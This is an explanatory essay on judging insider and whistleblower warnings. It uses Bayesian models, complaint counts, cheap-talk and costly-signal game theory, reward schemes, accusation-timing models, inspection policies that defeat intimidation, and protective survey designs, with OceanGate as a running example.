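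Varied evidence is not always stronger, either. Landes (2021) describes a series of surprising exceptions in Bayesian models, and one can be constructed from the Bovens–Hartmann model. Suppose the legislator thinks a source has only a 20% chance of being reliable, and that an unreliable source guesses, answering "unsafe" only 20% of the time. If two separate sources both answer "unsafe", her probability that the warning is true rises from 10% to 36%. If a single source gives that answer twice, it rises to 45%, because an unreliable source is unlikely to guess "unsafe" twice in a row. This holds only if the source guesses afresh each time. A faulty gauge may do that, but an employee who invented a story on Monday will repeat it on Tuesday, so his second statement adds no evidence.

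Unanimous support can also reduce confidence in a claim, a possibility that Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues examine in *Too good to be true*. Suppose the legislator questions employees in private, each of whom would say "unsafe" 75% of the time if the product were unsafe and 25% of the time if it were safe. She also thinks there is a 5% chance that somebody has coached all of them to say "unsafe" whatever the truth. If she questions three and all of them say "unsafe", she should put the probability that the product is unsafe at 44%. If she questions ten and all of them say it, she should put the probability at only 19%. Ten uncoached employees would all say "unsafe" just 6% of the time even if the product were unsafe, so coaching becomes a serious alternative explanation. Eight saying "unsafe" and two disagreeing would have been stronger evidence, because coached employees would all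 have said the same thing.

### What agreement can and cannot do

The philosophers C. I. Lewis and Laurence BonJour disagreed about whether agreement among witnesses can support a story if none of them has any credibility individually, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* describes. Lewis argued in 1946 that several rather unreliable witnesses who independently told the same story could make it highly probable, but only if each had at least a little credibility to begin with. BonJour replied in 1985 that they needed none, because if the witnesses really were independent, enough agreement would leave the truth as the only explanation.

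Olsson proved in 2002 that Lewis was right, given the usual definition of independence. Let A be the claim and E₁ and E₂ the two reports. If neither report has any value alone, then P(A | E₁) = P(A) and P(A | E₂) = P(A), so each has a likelihood ratio of 1. If the reports are independent given whether A is true, their combined ratio is the product 1 × 1 = 1, so P(A | E₁, E₂) = P(A). The same holds for a hundred such reports. But if each report had a ratio of only 1.1, 50 independent ones would have a combined ratio of more than 100.

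When several people make the same complaint, a legislator should ask whether any of them was in a position to know. If twenty salespeople say that a hull is weak but none of them has ever seen a test result, their agreement adds no evidence.

Some philosophers reject the terms of the proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Michael Huemer, who first made this argument against BonJour in 1997, later decided that it defined both independence and worthlessness badly. On his revised definitions, BonJour's position is at least consistent. *Reconciling probability theory and coherentism* (2014) matters more to an investigator, because it argues that the impossibility results don't apply when testimonies agree on incidental details. Suppose that two engineers who have never met both mention that the fire alarm interrupted the failed test. Two people inventing a story separately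 are unlikely to both think of the fire alarm. Either they were both there or they have compared notes, and the legislator can investigate whether they compared notes.

An unlikely story can be more convincing than a likely one, partly because witnesses are less likely to agree on it by chance. In their short survey *Bayesian Epistemology* (2010), Hartmann and Sprenger imagine witnesses who all pick the same person from a line-up of n people. A witness who is guessing will pick that person with probability 1/n, so a coincidence becomes less likely as the line-up grows. But the prior probability that this person is guilty also falls, which works against this effect.

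Which effect is larger depends on the number of witnesses. Suppose each witness has a 50% chance of being reliable and otherwise picks at random. In a line-up of two people, one witness makes the person he picks 75% likely to be guilty, and a second who independently picks the same person raises that to 90%. In a line-up of 100, one witness gets only to about 50%, but the second raises it to 99%. The accusation starts out much less probable in the larger line-up, but ends up more probable once two independent witnesses agree. Bovens and Hartmann call this "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning. They give a similar example in which two witnesses independently point to the same house in Tokyo as the place where a corpse is hidden.

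The effect disappears when there are only two possible answers. If the claim is just that the product is unsafe, people who are guessing will often agree by chance, and an unlikely claim stays unlikely. The two strangers who raised the legislator's estimate from 10% to 50% would raise it from 1% to only 8%. She should therefore ask each of them separately what exactly failed, where and when, because if both name the same weld, that is much stronger evidence than if both say "it's dangerous."

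### Counting complaints

In these models, the legislator chooses a person and asks him a question. In practice, insiders usually come to her, and she may not know how many others could have come forward but didn't. The company in the earlier example had 1,000 employees, each with a 0.1% chance of complaining about a safe product, so at least one false alarm was more likely than not. In a team of ten, the chance would be only 1%.

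She can do better by counting complaints. Suppose that each of the 1,000 has a 0.3% chance of complaining if the product is unsafe, so that she would expect three complaints on average, compared with one if it is safe. The standard formula for counts of rare, separate events is the Poisson distribution, in which the chance of exactly k events when one expects m is mᵏe⁻ᵐ / k!. Dividing the chance for m = 3 by the chance for m = 1 gives a simple likelihood ratio:

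likelihood ratio for k complaints = 3ᵏ × e⁻²

| Complaints | Chance if unsafe | Chance if safe | Likelihood ratio | A 10% prior becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 37% | 0.14 | 1.5% |
| 1 | 15% | 37% | 0.41 | 4% |
| 2 | 22% | 18% | 1.2 | 12% |
| 3 | 22% | 6% | 3.7 | 29% |
| 4 | 17% | 1.5% | 11 | 55% |
| 5 | 10% | 0.3% | 33 | 79% |

Suppose an outsider expects a company of a given size to produce one complaint if its product is safe and three if it is unsafe. A single complaint is then evidence that the product is safe. Five complaints are strong evidence that it is unsafe, even though each employee is only three times as likely to complain when the product is unsafe.

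These ratios apply only if she would have heard about every complaint. A regulator who runs the hotline can count the complaints, but a journalist who got a call from one employee knows only that there was at least one. That has a ratio of 1.5 and should make the journalist slightly more suspicious. Asking the hotline's staff one question may be enough to find out which calculation applies.

The result also depends heavily on how many complaints to expect from a safe company. If that number is two instead of one, the ratio for five complaints drops from 33 to 2.8. An outsider can estimate the number from the company's own record in quieter years, or from similar firms. A company that has just announced redundancies will probably get more complaints of every kind, so its quiet years would be a poor guide.

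The formula also assumes that employees decide separately whether to complain. If one person writes a letter and persuades four friends to sign it, the letter is closer to one complaint than to five. If each friend checked the test records before signing, the letter counts for more, but the legislator should still not use the formula's figure for five separate complaints.

### What colleagues' silence is worth

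When one engineer speaks up and his colleagues don't, the company will point to their silence. How much that silence matters depends on how likely they were to speak up if the claim was true.

Silence from people who knew the hull and felt free to talk is evidence against the claim. Suppose five such people worked on the hull, and each would report a danger with probability 0.30 if it were real and 0.03 if it were not, like the calm employee whose report took the legislator from 10% to 53%. One of the five reports, and the legislator knows that the other four have said nothing. Each silence has a likelihood ratio of 0.70 / 0.97, or about 0.72. Multiplying the four ratios gives 0.27, which lowers her estimate from 53% to 23%.

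Now suppose that everyone is afraid of losing their job, and that this fear cuts the probability of reporting to a fifteenth of what it was, leaving it at 0.02 if the danger is real and 0.002 if it isn't. A report is still ten times as likely if the danger is real. But colleagues would now almost certainly keep quiet either way, so their four silences have a combined likelihood ratio of 0.93, and the legislator stays at about 51%. When fear would have silenced people who had seen the danger, colleagues' silence is only weak evidence against the claim. It still isn't evidence for the claim, though a company's critics sometimes talk as though it were.

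OceanGate employees who knew the company had sued David Lochridge had a reason to keep quiet, whatever they thought of the hull. An outsider judging his warning should therefore have given little weight to the fact that nobody else had come forward.

The four colleagues may also all be silent for the same reason, such as a confidentiality agreement they all signed. In the example with free-speaking colleagues, suppose there is an even chance that a shared restriction has silenced the whole team. The combined ratio for the four is then 0.66 instead of 0.27, and the legislator ends at 42%.

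She can test whether fear explains the silence by offering the four private interviews and legal protection. If they then say that they watched the same tests and saw nothing wrong, she has four denials from people in a position to know, which are worth far more than their silence was. If they still refuse to talk, she has learned little. The silence of employees who never went near the hull should not count, because they would have had nothing to report whether or not it was flawed.

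All these calculations use a fixed probability that an employee will speak up. But employees, and the managers who answer them, may choose what to say based on the effect they expect it to have, and modeling that requires game theory.

### From belief to action

None of the figures so far tells the legislator what to do. Suppose that an inquiry costs C, and that if the claim is true it will avert a loss of L. If p is the probability that the claim is true, the inquiry saves pL on average, so it is worth its cost when pL is greater than C, or:

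p > C / L

If an inspection costs $200,000 and would prevent an accident costing $50 million, it is worth doing whenever the chance that the product is unsafe is above 0.4%. A ban might prevent the same accident but cost $20 million in lost sales and wages, so it is worthwhile only if that chance is above 40%. After the stranger's report, the legislator put the chance at 25%, which easily justifies the inspection but not the ban. If the company replies that the danger can't be proved, that is a reason not to ban the product, but it doesn't justify refusing an inspection.

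If this inspection would catch only half of the real defects, the threshold for ordering it doubles to 0.8%, which is still very low. The result also helps a legislator decide whether to ban the product. Suppose an inspection finds a fault in 90% of unsafe products and wrongly reports one in 5% of safe ones. A legislator who initially thinks the product is 25% likely to be unsafe would raise that to 86% after a bad result, well above the threshold for a ban, and lower it to about 3% after a good one. She can usually wait for the result if nobody is using the product in the meantime. If people are boarding a submersible next week, a short suspension may be justified even though a permanent ban would not be.

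The legislator thought the product was 10% likely to be unsafe before anybody complained, which was already far above 0.4%. By this rule the authorities should have inspected it, and every product like it, without any report. They don't inspect them all because they have too few inspectors, so inspecting one product means giving up whatever the inspectors would have found elsewhere. An insider's report is therefore mainly useful for deciding where to send them. Fifty inspections of companies chosen at random would reach about five unsafe products, while fifty inspections of companies where someone like the stranger had complained would reach twelve or thirteen.

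## What a report means when the speaker has something to gain or lose

An engineer who warns a legislator usually wants something, such as an inspection, a ban or her job back, and she can choose her words to get it. A legislator who realises this will discount what she says, and the engineer may then exaggerate to compensate. Game theory studies situations like this, in which each person's best choice depends on what the others do.

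### Cheap talk

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and nobody can verify it. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a listener can learn from such a message. In their model, a sender who knows some fact sends a message to a listener, whose response affects them both. If the two want different things, the sender in effect reveals only a range in which the truth lies, even when she knows it exactly.

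An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose danger runs from 0 to 100, and the legislator thinks every value equally likely. She wants her response to match the danger, so a danger of 40 calls for a response of 40. The engineer knows the true danger but is more cautious, and always wants a response 10 points above it.

If the legislator took exact figures at face value, an engineer who saw a danger of 40 would say 50. The legislator would learn to subtract 10, the engineer would start saying 60, and soon the figures would mean nothing. But the engineer can still credibly say "low" or "high" if they both take "low" to mean below 30. The legislator then responds with the middle of the range, 15 for "low" and 65 for "high". An engineer who sees a danger of 25 wants a response of 35, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so she honestly says "low". If she sees 35, she wants 45, which is closer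 to 65, so she honestly says "high". The dividing line has to be 30 because an engineer who sees 30 wants 40, which is halfway between the two responses.

The further apart their aims are, the fewer distinct messages the legislator can believe:

| Extra response the engineer wants | Most messages the legislator can believe |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 7 |
| 5 points | 3 |
| 10 points | 2 |
| 25 points or more | 1, which tells her nothing |

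Crawford and Sobel showed that talk is generally more informative when the speaker's and listener's preferences are closer. If a committed opponent of a product calls one defect "serious" and another "catastrophic", the legislator probably shouldn't read much into the difference. She can learn more from the opponent's reassurances. In the example, "low" narrows the danger to a range of 30 points, while "high" narrows it only to a range of 70.

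Consulting an independent expert as well can make the engineer less honest. She says "low" when she sees 25 because "high" would produce a response far stronger than even she wants. If the legislator already had good information from the expert, "high" would change the legislator's response only slightly, and the engineer would be more tempted to say it. Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025) find in *The Choice of Political Advisors* that a leader may therefore do better to exclude a like-minded but less informed adviser, so that a biased but better-informed one stays truthful. If the better-informed adviser is too biased, the leader should drop that adviser instead.

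Warnings about real products are rarely pure cheap talk, because some of the evidence is hard to fake. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models that Grossman and Milgrom introduced in 1981, in which people can withhold information but cannot lie about it. Under those rules, a company with excellent test records would show them, so the legislator would assume that any company that refused had worse ones. Companies with merely good records would then want to show theirs too, and so on, until only those with the worst records refused. In practice, a company with good records might also refuse in order to protect trade secrets. If the legislator offers to have an inspector read the records in confidence and the company still refuses, she has more reason to be suspicious.

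### Statements against interest

A warning is stronger evidence when it comes from someone who would rather not give it. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 10% chance that a product is unsafe, and can consult either a neutral engineer or a manager who is devoted to the product. The engineer calls 80% of unsafe products unsafe, and 20% of safe ones. The manager calls only 30% of unsafe products unsafe, but only 2% of safe ones.

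| Adviser | 10% after "unsafe" | 10% after "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral engineer | 31% | 3% |
| Devoted manager | 63% | 7% |

The manager's reassurance is nearly worthless, but his warning is worth much more than the engineer's. In the earlier example, a ban was worthwhile only above 40%. If a ban were the legislator's only option, she would leave the product on sale whatever the neutral engineer said, and only the manager could change her decision.

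In 1985, the political scientist Randall Calvert showed that a rational decision maker should sometimes choose biased sources, even if they are no easier to consult and she doesn't value bias for its own sake. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied this argument to foreign policy, where an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can alert a leader to a proposal's dangers.

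A report that goes against the speaker's leaning deserves more weight only if the listener is right about that leaning. Anyone can say "I have always believed in this company", and a manager who seems loyal may be trying to shift blame to another department. Old emails and past decisions are better evidence of his earlier views. David Lochridge's 2018 report on the Titan went against his interest in one way, because he earned his living from OceanGate's dives. But an inspector also has an interest in avoiding blame for a hull he passed.

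An attack can also help its target if it is weaker than the listener expected. Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce (2013), in *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters*, examine how negative information about a candidate could strengthen a rational voter's good opinion of them. Similarly, suppose a furious former safety director had access to every test record for ten years, and the worst he can report is late paperwork. The legislator might reasonably conclude there was nothing worse to find.

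### What a sacrifice shows

A costly signal is an act that is informative because a dishonest speaker would lose more by it than they would gain. An engineer who gives up a well-paid career to warn the public has done something that most people lying for advantage would not do. Her supporters often make the stronger claim that nobody would give up so much unless they were right.

A warning can be stronger evidence when the speaker has something to lose, as another invented example shows. As before, an honest engineer reports a danger with probability 0.30 if the product is unsafe and 0.03 if it is safe. Now add a 0.05 chance, in both cases, that an engineer invents a danger for private gain. If engineers lose nothing by speaking, the likelihood ratio is 0.35 / 0.08, or about 4.4, and a report raises the legislator's probability that the product is unsafe from 10% to 33%. If an engineer who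 speaks loses her career, and this deters every liar but no honest engineer, the ratio rises to 10 and a report raises the probability to 53%.

She should not go above 53% however much the engineer gives up, because all the remaining false alarms come from people who are honestly mistaken. The sacrifice is evidence that the engineer is sincere, but not that she read the test correctly. The economist Rasmusen remarks that some political action contains only the message "I want to change your mind very much!"

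A high risk to the speaker can even make the average report less accurate. Suppose no engineer lies, but there is a 0.01 chance that this one is a zealot who would condemn any hull. If speaking carries no risk, the ratio is 0.31 / 0.04, and a report raises the legislator's confidence in the warning to 46%. If the threat of dismissal silences nine in ten of the other engineers but none of the zealots, the ratio falls to 0.04 / 0.013, and a report raises her confidence only to 25%. But if the risk mainly silences people who have no more than a hunch, those who still speak will be right more often. It would help to know whether this engineer has ever approved a similar product, because a zealot would not have.

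A loss is evidence of a speaker's sincerity only if she expected it when she spoke. Someone who expected thanks and was surprised to lose her job did not choose that sacrifice. Lochridge, for example, may not have expected dismissal, since writing the report was part of his work. An engineer who speaks to a journalist after losing her job has less left to lose, so speaking shows less about her sincerity.

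Insiders often have reason to expect trouble. *Credibility of Crime Allegations* (Lee and Suen, 2020) cites a 1984 study of 86 state workers who had responded to harassment, 62% of whom reported retaliation by their employers. Companies can also choose how hard to retaliate to keep people quiet, as in a model by Chassang and Padró i Miquel. Laws that protect insiders make speaking up less risky, and so a weaker signal. According to *Whistleblowing* (Bigus and Momsen, 2023), protection may encourage claims without merit as well as spare people harm. Economists have also tested in the laboratory whether it encourages such claims.

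### Rewards, book deals and rival jobs

Some people who give up a career to report wrongdoing receive money in return. Under the False Claims Act, an American law against defrauding the government, a successful whistleblower can receive 15% to 30% of the money recovered. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, pays 10% to 30%. Bigus and Momsen report that the SEC awarded $564 million to 108 people in 2021, an average of about $5 million each, and that one person received $279 million in 2023.

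CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Whistleblowing Works* (2024) argues that under modern laws, people involved in corruption can make more by reporting it than by continuing. This supports the laws, but if the claim is right, reporting may be the profitable choice for those people, so the legislator can't treat their reporting as a sacrifice.

Whistleblower reward programmes pay only if the authorities recover money, so a large reward doesn't necessarily attract liars. Suppose reporting would cost an employee $500,000 in lost earnings, and the award would be $5 million. If the fraud is real and she has a 30% chance of winning, her expected award is $1.5 million. If she made it up and has a 1% chance, it is $50,000, which is less than she would lose by reporting. Under the False Claims Act, she may also have to pay the accused company's legal costs if she sued in bad faith and the government did not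 join the case.

*A theory of whistleblower rewards* (2016) weighs what whistleblowers personally stand to lose against the risk that a reward encourages false reports. It finds that rewards work better than employing police and investigators when that risk is small, but that the best reward does not simply shrink as the risk grows. An engineer who warns about a dangerous submersible may not qualify for a reward, since reward laws mostly concern fraud.

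Rewards can also affect the content and timing of a report. Bigus and Momsen point out that lawyers who earn a share of the recovery have a reason to make the case as broad as possible, so the legislator should check which allegations are based on what the insider saw. Depoorter and De Mot (2004) argue in *Whistle Blowing* that rewards tied to the amount recovered can give insiders a financial reason to let a fraud continue. A late report may therefore be true even if the insider delayed it to get a larger reward.

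Book sales, fame and a job with a competitor depend much less on whether the claim is true. A publisher may pay an advance before anyone has checked the story, and a competitor can benefit from a false accusation as well as a true one. The legislator should ask what the insider could have expected to gain when she first spoke. A contract she signed with a rival the week before is a reason for suspicion. A publisher's offer two years later can't explain her original warning, though it might explain a more dramatic version in the book.

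Rewarding insiders for telling the truth also works only if somebody can still examine the evidence. In *Can Society Function Without Ethical Agents?*, Strulovici (2020) gives the example of an athlete's two blood samples. The laboratory that tests the second sample can report whatever suits it, because no sample remains to check the result against. The laboratory that tests the first sample knows this, so it can't rely on the second test to confirm an honest result and has no incentive to be honest either. Strulovici proves that this problem can spread back through a long series of investigators if none of them cares about the truth for its own sake. Many insiders do care, so their reports still have value, but the proof is a good reason to secure evidence such as pieces of a hull or the original test files before anyone can destroy it.

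### Conscience, concern and spite

*An Economic Model of Whistle-Blower Policy* (Heyes and Kapur, 2009) examines how readily regulators should pursue tip-offs and how heavily they should punish the firms they catch. The answer depends on whether employees report out of conscience, concern for other people's welfare, or spite. In general, regulators should neither pursue every complaint nor impose the largest possible penalty, even if pursuing complaints costs nothing.

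The regulator's policy can change who reports and how firms behave, so even free information may not be worth having. This is easiest to see by considering each motive separately.

An employee who acts from conscience reports because she would feel guilty if she kept quiet. She would probably report whatever the regulator did next, so he could set aside her minor complaints and still hear about major ones. But she may report a trivial breach as readily as a deadly one, so the regulator has to judge for himself how serious it is.

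An insider who cares about people's welfare also considers what her report will do. If it might close the factory and put 500 colleagues out of work, she may stay silent about a moderate defect. She might report the same defect if the penalty were smaller. If she speaks despite a severe penalty, the outsider learns that she thinks the danger is grave.

A severe penalty makes a spiteful employee more eager to report, and so does a regulator who pursues every complaint. Whether she reports depends partly on how her managers treated her. If angry employees will bring in the regulator whether or not a firm follows the rules, the firm has less reason to follow them. This is one way pursuing every complaint could do harm even if it cost nothing.

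An outsider seldom knows which motive an insider has, and the insider may have all three. Chicago Booth's *Whistle-Blowers Act out of a Sense of Morality* describes an analysis of survey data from more than 42,000 US government employees, in which moral concerns mattered more to decisions about reporting than employees' feelings about their employers or fear of reprisal. That makes spite a poor default assumption, though a survey of government workers can't establish one engineer's motives.

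Many laws and company policies disqualify reports made from malice. *Malice and Whistleblowing* questions this, asking whether someone who personally seeks justice and an end to wrongdoing is acting from malice. An employee injured by a machine may want her manager punished and also be the best witness to what went wrong.

### When accusers watch each other

In practice, people often wait to see whether somebody else will speak first, but the discussion so far has assumed that each insider decides alone. The two main models of this behaviour concern allegations of crime, and they reach nearly opposite conclusions.

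Lee and Suen model accusations of sexual misconduct that leave no hard evidence. A guilty person may harm one victim in each of two periods. An innocent person may acquire a potential libeller in each period, someone with a grudge who is willing to lie. Speaking out is equally hard on victims and libellers, and both gain the same from an arrest, so the authorities can't tell them apart by what they are willing to endure. The only difference is that a victim thinks it more likely than a libeller does that another accuser exists, because offenders tend to repeat their crimes.

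In the version that Lee and Suen consider most realistic, the authorities make an arrest only after two accusations. Everyone then has a reason to wait, because the first accuser may suffer for nothing, while the second is sure to succeed. But speaking first can encourage someone else to come forward. Lee and Suen prove that the more an accuser expects someone else to join her, the more willing she is to go first.

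In one numerical example, a victim has a 60% chance that a second person also has an accusation to make, and a libeller has a 20% chance, so 41% of victims speak at once but only 17% of libellers do. Two prompt accusations then have a likelihood ratio of 7.24, which would raise an outsider's belief that they are true from 10% to 45%. If all victims and libellers spoke at once, the ratio would be only 3 and the outsider's belief would rise to 25%. A prompt accusation followed by a delayed one has a ratio of 5.14, which would raise it to 36%. Delayed reports are somewhat less credible because libellers are more inclined to wait for an opportunity, but a delay does not prove that the accuser is lying, since 59% of victims in the example also hold back at first.

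The result reverses if the authorities will act on a single accusation. A victim who expects another accuser to come forward can then leave the reporting to that person, so victims speak promptly less often than false accusers do.

The model applies best to a company that habitually cuts corners. An engineer who has seen her managers skip one test has reason to think that colleagues have seen them skip others, while someone who invented the story does not. But an engineer may sincerely misread a test, whereas a victim of assault knows what happened to her. A mistaken engineer will expect support as confidently as one who is right, so a prompt report is evidence against lying but not against error. Insiders may also delay for innocent reasons, such as complaining to their managers first or looking for another job. An outsider can check whether a late accuser wrote anything down at the time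 of the events.

Pei and Strulovici (2021), in *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility*, assume that the wrongdoer plans ahead. He might be a manager with two opportunities to break the law, each with a different potential witness. Either witness may hold a grudge against him or feel loyal to him. An accuser suffers more if the judge acquits the manager, because he can then retaliate.

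A judge can pool accusations against a defendant or consider them separately. If a defendant is 80% likely to have committed each of two unrelated crimes, he is 96% likely to have committed at least one. A judge who requires 90% certainty would convict him only by pooling the accusations. Pei and Strulovici note that firms routinely pool accusations when deciding whether to dismiss someone.

Suppose the judge pools the accusations, and the penalty is very large compared with what the manager gains from a crime. In equilibrium, the judge convicts only if both witnesses accuse the manager, so he commits at most one crime to avoid creating two real witnesses. Someone who saw a crime can then infer that the other potential witness did not. She expects no support and fears retaliation, so she hesitates to come forward. Someone who saw nothing thinks it more likely that the other person did, and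 if he has a grudge, he is more willing to add a false accusation. True and false accusations become almost equally common, and the likelihood ratio of each approaches 1. Two accusations with a ratio of 1.1 each would move a legislator's estimate only from 10% to 12%.

If the judge treats the charges separately, the manager's crimes are uncorrelated and the reports remain informative. Pooling the charges can still deter crime better, particularly when many potential witnesses are prone to making false accusations, but the judge then convicts innocent people almost as often as guilty ones.

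When an official could end someone's career or close a company, five vague accusations that seem damning together may be weak evidence, so it's worth first asking how well the evidence supports each one. This concern fits an executive who might risk one carefully hidden fraud better than a firm with a careless safety culture. It also depends on the penalty being severe, so it doesn't apply to a legislator who is only deciding whether to order an inspection.

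### Colleagues with something to hide

Neither model includes colleagues who know a report is true but would suffer for confirming it. They are central to Ercole's (2026) explanation, in *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure*, of why Britain's National Health Service (NHS) so often rejects its own staff's warnings. In Ercole's model, somebody reports a problem to the managers of an NHS trust, an organisation that runs hospitals. Each colleague has an imperfect idea of how serious the problem is, and can support the report, stay silent or build a case against the reporter. Managers then accept or reject the report, based partly on how many colleagues support it.

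A colleague who gives evidence invites questions about her own conduct. If nurses on a ward have been skipping checks for years, any nurse who confirms this may have to explain why she skipped them too. In a simplified notation, she supports the report only if the problem seems more serious than a cutoff θ*:

θ* = [k + H + D × s / (1 − s)] / B

Here k is what she loses directly by supporting the report, such as time, and H is the harm she expects from scrutiny of her own conduct. D is what she gains by staying silent if managers reject the report, and s is the share of colleagues whose support managers require before accepting it. B measures the credit she gets for supporting a report that managers accept. This credit grows with the seriousness of the problem.

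With invented values of k = 1, D = 2, B = 1 and s = 1/2, a colleague with nothing to hide supports the report if the seriousness is above 3. If H is 3, she supports it only above 6. If managers also want support from three quarters of the staff instead of half, the cutoff rises to 10. Wrongdoing that involves nearly everyone may therefore produce the fewest supporting witnesses. Protecting the original reporter's job doesn't change this, and in the model it can increase the number of reports without increasing the share that managers accept.

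An outsider who hears that no colleagues support a reporter should ask what they would be admitting by supporting her. The outsider should also check complaints about her, especially if they began after she spoke and come from people her report could implicate. Ercole cites an independent review of University Hospitals Birmingham, which described colleagues as well as managers labelling people who raised concerns as difficult or clinically weak. Cases like this show that the behaviour occurs, but not how much of it comes from fear of self-incrimination rather than loyalty or an honest belief that the reporter is wrong.

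When managers change jobs often, their successors inherit files that record the outcome of each complaint but not the reasoning behind it. A new manager who finds several complaints marked "unsubstantiated" will trust the next one less, even if the earlier ones failed only because witnesses were afraid to talk. Before counting such a file against an insider, an outsider should find out whom the investigators interviewed and whether those people could have told the truth without incriminating themselves.

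## Reporting systems that make honest reports more likely

Secret reporting may not be enough to overcome witnesses' fear of retaliation. If only three people saw a failed test, their manager will know that one of them talked as soon as inspectors arrive, and he can threaten all three in advance. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, worked out what a regulator should do about this when it can't verify what a witness says.

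### Why acting only on complaints fails

Their model has a regulator, a manager who may break the rules, and an employee who sees what he does. It runs in four steps:

1. The regulator announces how often it will inspect after a complaint, and how often after a report of "no problem".
2. The manager decides whether to break the rules, and tells the employee how badly he will punish her if inspectors come.
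3. The employee reports either "problem" or "no problem".
4. The regulator follows its announced policy. If it inspects, the manager carries out his threat.

The manager never sees the employee's report, but he can see whether inspectors come. If the regulator inspects only after complaints, an inspection proves that she complained. The manager can therefore threaten her with severe retaliation for complaining. The threat keeps her quiet, so nobody inspects and he never has to carry it out. The regulator receives no complaint and can't tell whether the firm is honest or the employee is too frightened to report wrongdoing.

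Inspecting some firms after "no problem" reports weakens a manager's threat against an employee. Silence protects her less because she may suffer anyway. The manager will also sometimes have to carry out his threat, which harms him too, for example through a lawsuit or the loss of a good worker.

Chassang and Padró i Miquel illustrate this with payoffs in arbitrary units. The manager gains 5 by breaking the rules and loses 10 if inspectors then come. Each unit of harm he does the employee costs him 20. If inspectors catch him, she gains 4 if she reported him and 1 if she kept quiet, minus any harm he does her. From these values one can calculate how much the manager can gain by breaking the rules under different policies:

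| Inspections after a complaint | Inspections after "no problem" | Manager's best result from breaking the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 5 |
| 50% | 1% | 4.1 |
| 50% | 5.2% | 0 |
| 100% | 5.2% | 0.2 |
| 100% | 10.3% | −5 |

The third policy stops the wrongdoing with the fewest inspections. If the employee complains, the manager has a 50% chance of losing 10, which cancels his gain of 5. To silence her, he must threaten about 4.35 units of harm, and he would lose 87 by inflicting it. Even if she stays silent, inspectors have a 5.2% chance of coming, and he would then lose 97 in total, so on average he again loses the 5 he gained.

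If the regulator starts inspecting after every complaint and changes nothing else, breaking the rules becomes worthwhile again. An inspection is then stronger evidence that the employee complained, so a smaller threat is enough to silence her. The published version, *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019), concludes that authorities stop receiving reports if they respond to them too readily.

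A legislator could hardly defend ignoring half of all complaints about a submersible that might kill people. Chassang and Padró i Miquel recognise that this would look bad, and suggest that a government could act on every complaint and adjust only how often it inspects firms that nobody complained about. In the example, it would inspect about one in ten of those firms.

Britain's accounting regulator may have encouraged complaints by also investigating companies that no one had complained about. Until 2004 the Financial Reporting Review Panel investigated company accounts only after a complaint, and it received about four complaints a year. It then began examining another 180 to 270 companies a year on its own initiative, and complaints rose to about 50 a year. A company's auditor is often best placed to complain, and under the old system the company would have known whom to blame. But European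 accounting standards were changing in the same years, so Chassang and Padró i Miquel treat the case only as an illustration.

### Estimating what nobody reports

Chassang and Padró i Miquel prove that any complaint rate under a single policy is compatible with any level of wrongdoing, from none to universal. Complaints may be few because employees are afraid, or many because malicious employees want to make trouble for honest managers.

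A regulator can learn more by changing both inspection rates in the same proportion. Suppose it randomly divides similar firms into two groups. In group A it inspects after 20% of complaints and 2% of "no problem" reports, and in group B after 40% and 4%. In both groups a complaint makes an inspection ten times as likely, so an inspection gives the manager the same evidence that his employee complained. If his conduct is the same under either policy, he has the same reason to threaten her, and she has the same reason to speak or keep quiet. Any difference in complaints must therefore come from managers who behave better when inspections are more frequent.

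If employees complain at 30% of the firms in group A and 18% of those in group B, at least 12% of firms break the rules under light inspection but not under heavy inspection. So at least 12% of the firms in group A are breaking the rules, and at least 12% of those in group B are not. The true amount of wrongdoing could be much higher, because firms that break the rules under both policies don't affect the difference. More complaints in group B than in group A would also be a sign of better conduct, because a manager who obeys the rules has less to fear from an inspection and may stop trying to silence a malicious employee.

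The model predicts no difference between the groups until managers have had time to adjust. The regulator must also keep the ratio fixed. In one of the paper's examples, a regulator inspects more often but lets the ratio fall, and complaints drop from 70% of firms to 30% while wrongdoing rises from zero to 30%. The extra inspections affect honest managers too, and some of them decide that honesty is no longer worthwhile.

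### Surveys that protect the person answering

Background inspections give a witness an innocent explanation for the inspectors' arrival. The statistician Stanley Warner offered people who answer surveys a similar kind of cover in 1965, with a method called randomised response. In a common version, each person rolls a die in private, says "yes" on a 1 or a 2, and otherwise tells the truth. Nobody can tell what a particular "yes" means, but the researcher can still estimate the total:

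true share = (share saying "yes" − 1/3) / (1 − 1/3)

If 40% say "yes", the estimate is 10%.

The method begins to fail when frightened employees ignore the die and say "no". The fewer people who say "yes" because of the die, the more incriminating each "yes" becomes, which frightens others into saying "no" as well. In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by having the survey system add the false answers itself, a method they call hard garbling. Chassang and Zehnder's *Secure Survey Design in Organizations* (2024) found in laboratory experiments that hard garbling worked better than direct questions. Randomised response also did better than their theory predicted, and false accusations biased the estimates slightly.

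Boudreau and colleagues tried hard garbling in a telephone survey of 2,245 workers at two garment factories in Bangladesh. They asked whether the worker's supervisor had threatened or harassed them in the past year. Some workers got direct questions. The interviewers told the others that the system would record at least one in every five answers as "yes", whatever the workers said. After removing the automatic answers, the researchers estimated these rates:

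| | Direct questions | Hard garbling |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | 8.7% | 13.5% |
| Physical harassment | 1.9% | 5.7% |
| Sexual harassment | 2.8% | 7.7% |

Chatting with workers to build trust, or not asking which team they were on, had no clear effect.

The interviewers also told the garbling group that it was safe to report a problem, so reassurance alone might explain the difference. To check, the researchers directly asked everyone another sensitive question, about supervisors who obstructed requests for leave. The garbling group was no more likely to say "yes", which suggests that the protection mattered more than the reassurance.

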